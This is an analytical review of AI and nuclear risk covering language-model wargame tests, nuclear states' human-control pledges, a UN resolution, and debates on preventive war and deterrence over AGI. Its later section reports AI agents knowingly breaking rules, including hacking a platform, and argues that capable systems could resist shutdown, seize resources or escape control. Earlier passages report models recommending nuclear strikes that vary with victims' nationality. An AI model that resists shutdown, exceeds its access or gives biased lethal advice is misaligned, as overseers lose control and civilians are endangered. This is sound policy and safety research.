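Tests of newer models are scarce. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, November 2026) is a small, informal one that included three Claude 5.5 models. Despite the title, one of its main cases concerned a strike on a missile battery hidden in a crowded district. The battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the district's residents were Chinese and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and Haiku 5.5 showed it more weakly. The test suggests that nationality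 still affects the decisions of at least one newer model, but it cannot show whether newer models are more or less willing to recommend nuclear weapons.

### From a model's advice to a government's decision

The experiments with language models most strongly support Johnson's and Shanahan's warnings about advice. They show that a model can give fluent, reasoned recommendations that change with the language, the country or the deadline, or simply from one attempt to the next. Geist and Lohn had worried that an adviser would have no data from a real nuclear exchange, and these models instead draw on what people have written about one.

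Payne's results also bear on his own earlier forecasts. In 2018 he feared that a machine instructed to protect its country's credibility would keep escalating after human leaders had changed their minds. The models he tested wrote constantly about credibility and never conceded anything, which fits that fear, although the scoring gave them no reason to concede. He had also expected machines to lack the human tendency to fight hardest to avoid a loss. GPT-5.2 became most aggressive when it was about to lose, much as Johnson would have predicted of a system that learned from human writing. But a player with no aversion to loss would also gamble on the last turn if nothing else could win.

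Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for thought in each one, and GPT-5.2 went through the same stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore did not test the claim that faster war would leave leaders too little time to decide. None of the experiments tested whether AI can find hidden missiles. Only RAND's game came close to testing a battle between autonomous weapons, and in that game people imagined what the machines would do.

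Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. This applies especially to rates of nuclear use, because a model's recommendation would have to pass through staff officers, ministers and allies before it became a decision, and no one knows how many of them would repeat it, question it or ignore it. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the models' behaviour is worth studying. Experiments with people have a related weakness, because an MP answering a questionnaire knows that the scenario is hypothetical.

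For the same reason, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames with language models should be used for now to find faults in the models. He says their results should not inform military plans or policy without a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that others can check. One danger he identifies is that when a model also acts as referee, its wording decides both what a player attempts and what happens as a result.

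Horowitz and Kahn studied people who received simple advice, while Payne and Jensen's team studied more complex advice without giving it to anyone. Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving experienced officers the same crisis, with some working alone and others receiving a model's recommendation, which would sometimes be deliberately wrong. Comparing the groups would show how far bad advice changes a decision. The experiment could also test whether officers notice when a second run of the same model contradicts the first.

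## Since 2022: what nuclear-armed states have promised and done

While researchers were running these experiments, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states said publicly that people would stay in control of their nuclear weapons. Most of the commitments are a single sentence in a longer document, and their scope depends on the wording. Some governments promised human control only over the decision to fire, while others also included the information behind it and the orders that follow.

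### The pledges in order

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, records what governments have said since.

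Britain moved first, promising in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", wording that allows for such use. In August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear powers. They promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In October, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

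"Informing" is the most demanding word in any of these texts, because it extends the promise to warning sensors and advisers.

In February 2023 the State Department put nearly the same sentence into a proposed declaration on military AI. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it a cardinal proposal. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the current version of the declaration no longer has such language. Even *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, a November 2024 brief from the Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, still described the declaration as recommending a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. About sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

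In May 2024, Paul Dean of the US State Department asked China and Russia to make the same promise, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covered only that decision, but a Chinese white paper a year later added that people must take ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapon systems under human control.

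In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which covers carrying out an order but not the information that led to it. In May 2026, in a report for that year's NPT conference, the Trump administration reaffirmed the pledge to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The new wording omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which makes it firmer in one respect and looser in another. It is unknown whether the drafters meant anything by the change.

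Russia has been the most guarded. It told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human judgment already plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation).

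| State | Main text | Information given to leaders | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Posture review, 2022; NPT report, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Britain and France | Joint paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the blueprint of a 2024 summit in Seoul, which repeats the joint paper's wording | Covered | Covered | Covered |
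| China | Statement with Biden, 2024; white paper, 2025 | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered only in general terms |
| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Covered in general terms | Unclear |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |

Pakistan's position is weaker than its row in the table implies, because the Seoul blueprint calls human control "especially crucial" but doesn't bind anyone to maintain it. Israel and North Korea have made no pledge, and North Korea's 2022 law on automatic strikes suggests a move away from human control.

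### What the words leave open

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" covers weapons that attack targets. A person is in the loop if the weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act by itself but a supervisor can stop it. The definition does not fit an early-warning program, which engages no targets.

The association's 2024 brief describes an older meaning of the phrase in nuclear command, under which people verified and analysed what the warning systems reported, dealt with technical faults, and made the launch decision. Petrov was doing the first of these jobs in 1983. If a government replaced his whole shift with a program but left the final choice to its leader, it would abandon the older practice, yet it could still say it had kept a promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

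Suppose a program reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence and offers a president three responses, and the president picks one six minutes later. A human was in control under the Indian wording and under that of Biden and Xi. Under the American, British and French wording, the answer depends on what the officers who passed on the report had to do. None of the three texts specifies whether an officer must see the sensor readings, have time to check them, or have the authority to hold the report back.

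SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons had centred on one principle, keeping a human in the loop. Seven months later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) still found little clarity about national positions or the meaning of the main terms. The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

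### A resolution without nuclear-armed supporters

States without nuclear weapons tried to turn the principle into a common rule. According to United Nations records, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico wrote the draft that the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In the resolution, which has no legal force, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems would not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

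The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations press service. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, collects their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks outside command systems and differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

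The votes do not prove that the pledges were insincere. The resolution covers whole command networks, which is more than China or India had promised, and it asks for published doctrine. Two months later, India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds the same conviction in that statement and the resolution. The Western objection is more revealing, because the resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and the reduction of nuclear risk. The three Western governments had already promised human control over informing and executing decisions, but they evidently wanted to keep other uses open.

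The United States had also hardened its position on UN talks on AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it voted against a broader resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, warning of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI. Kimball called such exchanges inconclusive. A few weeks before the Geneva meeting, the NPT conference had ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

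Since then the pressure has come mostly from countries without nuclear weapons. Mexico's foreign secretary, Roberto Velasco, said in November that his country was promoting an initiative to keep AI from deciding whether to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). In December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons asked every nuclear-armed state to keep its arsenal under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

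### What armed forces have adopted

The United States has disclosed the most, though not much. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that advanced AI would give commanders a decision-making advantage and help combine conventional and nuclear capabilities. His successor, Richard Correll, told a congressional committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped analyse vast streams of data.

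Kimball cites both statements as signs of rapid integration. They show that AI is in use at the headquarters responsible for nuclear war. But Strategic Command also has non-nuclear duties, and Correll was also showing Congress that he was following the Pentagon's "AI-first" policy. Neither statement makes clear whether the software handles missile warnings or helps planners choose nuclear targets.

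Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in a 2024 article, "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability", that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. Looking back in June 2026, they wrote that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but that work in this area continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

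Three months later Isabelle Williams, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), published *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She warned that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Scharre and Depp were writing about priorities, and a department can still carry out a low-priority project. They and Williams also define nuclear systems differently. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon's main efforts include planning and intelligence analysis. Williams counts such tools as part of the nuclear problem whenever their output could affect how leaders interpret a warning. By her definition, nuclear integration can advance quickly even while projects labelled "nuclear" have low priority.

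Williams would seriously disagree with Scharre and Depp only about how much AI has entered the dedicated systems for nuclear warning and launch. She names no such system. Her examples of tools already in use come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and she infers that nuclear operations will be next. The inference is reasonable, because the same analysts and networks often serve both conventional and nuclear operations, but Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon is more direct evidence.

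Less is publicly known about the other eight countries. Russia has Perimeter and Poseidon, neither of which clearly depends on modern AI. Britain and France have not ruled out using AI, but neither has described a program. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Kimball, describes China, Russia and the United States as racing to put AI into nuclear command, but it identifies no Chinese or Russian system. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have disclosed almost nothing.

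As far as outsiders can tell, governments have behaved much as the cautious early writers expected. Boulanin and colleagues predicted slow adoption, and Johnson thought commanders would use AI as an aid but keep the launch decision for themselves. No government is known to have built the automatic system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Secrecy limits what this can prove, because outsiders would probably learn of a failed warning program only after it caused an incident, and perhaps not even then.

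### Whether the articles changed policy

Horowitz is the clearest link between the journals and the pledges. From 2022 to 2024 he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense and ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities. While he was there, the administration published its posture review and launched the declaration on military AI, which he has since described as a first step towards shared norms. He was well placed to bring the literature's ideas into government. But the Pentagon may have hired him because it already held similar views, and no drafter seems to have said publicly that any article changed the pledges' wording.

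The pledge would probably have come without the articles. Britain, France and the United States called human control their "long-standing policy" in 2022. The commission had recommended a declaration in 2021, and its vice-chair, Robert Work, had put AI at the centre of the Third Offset strategy before most of the articles were published. Ideas also passed from government to the journals. Years before he wrote about nuclear stability, Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, the source of the definition of "in the loop".

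Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 statement a valuable first step and say they had argued for it, but they do not claim to have caused it. Britain had been encouraging other nuclear powers to make such commitments since June 2022, and Dean's public request was part of that campaign.

The literature is easier to recognise in resolution 80/23, whose preamble lists automation bias, shorter response times, and misleading outputs as possible causes of unintended nuclear use. Diplomats from Malta or Kiribati may never have read the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, but SIPRI and the Arms Control Association had been making the same arguments in reports written for diplomats. The literature thus reached these governments indirectly, though they had no nuclear policies to change.

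The nuclear-armed states' pledges address only one of the three early warnings, the one about nuclear command. None of the seven promised to stop using AI to search for mobile launchers and submarines, or to keep fast autonomous weapons away from an opponent's nuclear forces. Such promises would have required them to give up military advantages, whereas they gave up nothing by leaving the launch decision with the president, since no president wanted to hand it over. If the articles had been driving policy, the states would probably have made at least one concession that a defence ministry disliked.

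### Fail-safe reviews, incident agreements and firebreaks

Williams proposes fail-safe reviews, which a government can adopt alone. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of whether nuclear and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take account of AI, because older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

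A review would at least produce a list of where AI is in use, which outsiders lack and some governments may too. Finding reviewers would be hard because, as Williams points out, the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. Periodic reviews also work less well for software that its supplier updates every few weeks than for hardware such as a missile silo. Because governments would keep most of the findings secret, a review could make a country's forces safer without reassuring its rival.

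Confidence-building measures are meant to reassure rivals and are less formal than arms control treaties. They include exchanges of information, visits by observers, rules for encounters between forces, and limits on military readiness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an agreement to keep launch decisions in human hands, which would still let states use AI to recognise patterns in warning data. He expects the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to sign and the most likely to automate. The agreement might therefore mainly attract the states least likely to automate.

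Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would notify each other about autonomous systems they had deployed and share information about them. In Leys's story, an American robot submarine sinks a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire. Under such an agreement, Beijing would already know that these submarines existed, and Washington could use the agreed channel to report at once that it had lost contact with them, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the report. Horowitz concedes that states cannot directly observe how autonomous a weapon is, that the arrangement would work best in peacetime, and that the original agreement reduced the danger only mildly. Sharing details might also help a rival improve its own weapons.

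In July 2026, Kimball proposed stricter limits to an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. He wants "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block any step towards nuclear use that a human had not approved. Warning software would have no physical connection to launch systems, and planners would not use AI to select nuclear targets before or during a war. States would report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI in their command systems. Also in July, a group of laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists issued an appeal from Rome, urging governments to act before AI was recklessly introduced into nuclear operations.

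All these agreements face the objection Saltini and Pan raised in War on the Rocks in December 2024, that there is no simple way to verify a pledge of human control, even if every nuclear-armed state makes one. Kimball's separate proposal to freeze the number of missile launchers would be easier to verify, because Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and satellites can help count them. Satellites can't show whether officers or a program approve each step inside a command centre.

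Inspectors inside the building would not learn much more. They could watch an officer turn a key, but the next software update might make the key unnecessary, and the hosts would be reluctant to show code that an enemy could search for flaws. Kimball's physical separation is easier to demonstrate, since a visitor can see that no cable joins two machines in the room, but the visitor cannot rule out a connection elsewhere.

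A government that automated its nuclear launches to deter an attack would normally want its enemy to know, although the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret. It would have no such reason to reveal software that summarises intelligence or ranks targets, and the pledges are vaguest about these uses.

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that agreements would be hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risk through self-imposed limits. A rival has no particular reason to trust such limits, but a country's own legislators may be able to enforce them. Members of Congress with the right clearances can ask the head of Strategic Command which programs handle warning data and who checks the results, and they can withhold funding if the answers are unsatisfactory.

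## Since 2023: preventive war and loss of control enter the debate

The pledges of human control, like the early articles, are based on the assumption that AI is a tool a government adds to a sensor, a weapon or a staff. This leaves out two dangers. Governments might fight over who gets AGI first, and a system might become so capable that its owner could no longer control it.

Nick Bostrom had discussed both preventive war and loss of control in his 2014 book, and fast progress in language models made them seem less remote. In 2023, as Rendall and colleagues recount, 2,778 experts surveyed gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence, meaning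 AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to get it first. A government that believes this also has to expect its rivals to believe it.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Ellsberg's critical risk concerns pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it expects an attack soon. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be much weaker later and would rather fight while it still has a chance. It may be quite sure that nobody is about to attack it.

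James Fearon's 1995 theory explains why negotiation may not prevent such a war. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it is strong, and the declining state knows this.

A simple model with invented figures shows the motive. Two rivals dispute something worth V, and in peacetime each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Let p₁ be one state's chance today, p₂ its chance after the other has AGI, and C its cost of fighting. War now looks better when

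(p₁ − p₂) × V > C.

If V is 100 and the state's chance would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, it stands to lose 40, so a war in which it would lose 30 looks worthwhile. A credible promise to keep the shares equal would remove the motive for war.

Against a nuclear-armed rival, C might be 1,000, and open war makes no sense, but sabotage still could. Suppose an operation costs 5 and has an even chance of stopping the rival's project for good. On average it saves the state 20, a net gain of 15, so it looks attractive if the chance of it leading to nuclear war is below 1.5 per cent. No government could reliably tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

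*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to rapid AI progress, begins with a cruder estimate. Powerful AI might be equally likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth of its present level or to multiply it by ten, which would make the risk about five times higher on average than it is now.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expected rivals to choose sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They argued that each state would hold back from trying to build superintelligence alone because it would expect others to wreck the project by covert sabotage, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They named this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual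 assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of how states would behave. But the Center for AI Safety calls it a deterrence strategy in its summary of the paper, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends it as a policy. States could behave as the paper describes even if the policy is unwise.

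The comparison with MAD is loose. Under MAD, a government carries out its threat only after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it has to act first, against research that has harmed nobody, based on its own guess about how close that research is to success.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise further objections in *Against racing to AGI*. A well-defended project might resist spies and hackers, leaving missiles as the only way to stop it. A government might then bomb a data centre that it wrongly believed held a hidden project. Better chips and algorithms would also make large data centres less necessary, so the threat would delay development but not stop it permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could be even more dangerous.

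Researchers at RAND have looked for alternatives to such threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, regardless of how fast AI develops. In the model, resilience raises p₂. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack beforehand.

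The fear of a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival has little historical support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, before China's first nuclear test, American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme but decided against it. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would be unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that the United States did accept a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

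### If the leader strikes first

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib worried more about the country leading in AGI. Its advantage might last only until its rivals had AGI too, which would give it a reason to attack while it was still ahead. Goldstein and Salib thought everything then depended on whether AGI could disarm nuclear forces, which they doubted but did not rule out.

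If it can't, they argued, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If America lost, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, though it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. The winner might fight more proxy wars, confident of winning them.

If AGI did seem able to disarm nuclear forces, frightened governments would take dangerous precautions. They might let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weak state might threaten to cause nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile in place, which even perfect missile defences could not prevent. This threat is doubtful, because nuclear winter depends mainly on smoke from burning cities and a remote explosion would produce much less of it. Horowitz had already expected insecure states to take the other precautions,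 and AGI gives them a new reason to feel insecure.

### Whether racing pays

People who favour a race to AGI usually see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and change its payoffs in two steps. The first three columns of figures are theirs, and only the order of the numbers within a column matters. The figures in the last column are invented to illustrate their further point that cooperation has its own benefits.

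| Outcome for one state | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | If a decisive lead is also less likely | If cooperation also pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers include the three from the early literature (fast autonomous weapons, exposed nuclear forces and AI in military decisions), with citations to Horowitz and to Geist and Lohn. They also include preventive war, misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, and several ways in which people might lose control.

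Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country will gain a decisive lead, because AI may improve in many small steps. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could stay close by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or by stealing those models, which AI companies could not prevent when the paper was written. AI that rapidly improved itself might open a large gap, but it would also be harder to control, and a country that lost control of its AI could not use its lead.

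Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the third column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. Racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. Their conclusion requires something like the last column, where a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Alternatively, a catastrophe caused by a race might be worse than losing to the rival, which would make "both race" the worst outcome and remove the reason to join a race. They mention this possibility but leave it out of the figures.

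Under the payoffs in the last column, a government's main task is to reassure its rival. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a full race had begun, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence. Both teams warn that American talk of a race could start one.

### When the owner loses control

Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, wrote the 2026 paper with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They describe three risks of a race to AGI: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, or the AI may escape human control. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races.

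The third comes from how developers train AI. They reward the behaviour they want but cannot be sure why a system behaves that way. It may have learned a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour in training, or a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Rendall and colleagues argue that systems already break rules knowingly, and cite the case in the summer of 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A much more capable system would have reason to resist being switched off, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gains resources. It could harm people without being hostile to them.

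Racing would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. It would also give the least cautious developer the most influence. If ten projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent.

Deterrence theory handles the first two risks well. It has long dealt with shifts of power and security dilemmas, and MAIM's threats are modeled on those of the Cold War. The theory also covers part of the third risk. People might want to shut down an AI before it became too strong, and the AI, expecting this, might act first. This mutual fear could lead to a fight even if both sides preferred to cooperate.

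But deterrence also needs a threat that works. It assumes an opponent that controls its own forces and has something it values to lose, such as a government's cities. It is hard to identify an equivalent for a program that can copy itself to other computers. The obvious threat is to switch the program off, but that would also give it a reason to act before anyone could do so. Retaliating against the country that built it would be useless, because that country's government would no longer control the program either.

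Cold War strategists knew that control could fail and worried a great deal about accidental launches, but they were not thinking of a weapon that kept making plans against its owner. Payne came closer in 2018 with his principal–agent problem, but the machine he described was still carrying out its instructions.

A loss of control could also start an ordinary war between countries. If one country's AI broke into another's military network without orders, the victim would probably assume the attack was deliberate. The owner's denial would sound like Moscow's excuse about its targeting software in Leys's story of the Turkish jet.

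The third risk gives rivals one reason to help each other. In most arms races, each side is glad when the other's weapons fail, but no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Each therefore has an interest in sharing what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

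The likelihood of the third risk is still disputed. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but this is only a measure of opinion. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If the comparison is fair, it also weakens their own account of such a system's goals. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish how much a government should give up to be cautious.

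### Doubts about speed and superintelligence

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on whether developing AGI quickly is dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have. She compares those years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten the uncertain years before AGI, provided that governments could track each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. AGI might then calm later crises by simulating how each side would interpret the other's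 moves.

Her argument depends on how much more dangerous each year of fast development would be. A 1 per cent annual risk of war over twenty years adds up to about 18 per cent, almost the same as a 4 per cent annual risk over five years. Shortening the period from twenty years to five therefore reduces the total risk only if the annual risk rises less than about fourfold.

Kreps's case depends mostly on transparency, which a race tends to destroy. She conceded that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He expected competitors to cut corners on safety. If his timing is closer to right, the uncertain period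 will be short whatever governments do, which removes most of the reason to hurry.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) question the attention to superintelligence. They argue that existing AI can raise the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders more information than they can absorb, some of it false or out of context. Their main evidence is an experiment on human judgement, in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. About 32 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 28 per cent supported one that would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5 per cent, but support for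 using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public, not presidents. It does show that even when people have accurate figures, adding a worse option can make a terrible one look moderate. A planning program that generates many strike options could have the same effect without recommending any of them.

Slovic and Lin also link to a September 2026 CNN report about the American military's AI and false intelligence on a Chinese ship. The same month, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger between nuclear powers. Shanahan had warned about errors of this kind, which do not require AGI. But present dangers are not evidence against later ones, and a government can both check its intelligence software and restrain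 a race.

### The influence of the early articles

Citations give some support to the view that the early articles prepared the way for these arguments, although the articles may instead have kept strategists' attention on missiles and launch orders. Rendall and colleagues draw on Payne, Horowitz and Johnson for the dangers of war, and cite Ayoub and Payne's 2016 article when discussing conflict between people and AI. Horowitz also co-edited the 2025 collection, which brought established scholars such as Fearon into the debate about AGI.

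Other evidence suggests that the two lines of work developed separately. Bostrom had written about preventive war before the nuclear articles appeared. Goldstein and Salib complained in 2025 that discussions of military AGI generally ignored nuclear deterrence. They named Aschenbrenner as one of the few exceptions but mentioned none of the journal articles. Even an author who cites a journal article may have looked for academic support only after forming a view.

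The main evidence that the nuclear frame confined discussion is the field's long concentration on narrow AI, but most strategists thought AGI was far away, which explains that concentration more simply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Early strategic studies among them often dealt with military AI, but Hatz found that the nuclear comparison had also helped make radical proposals respectable, such as international control of the most dangerous technology. Hatz selected all 43 works because they use the comparison, so they cannot show which ideas it crowded out.

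By 2026 the nuclear debate may in turn have had some influence on the study of existential risk from AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes the nuclear question as an essential part of that much larger field. Better evidence would have to come from the journals' files, which would show whether editors received papers on AGI before 2023 and why they rejected them.
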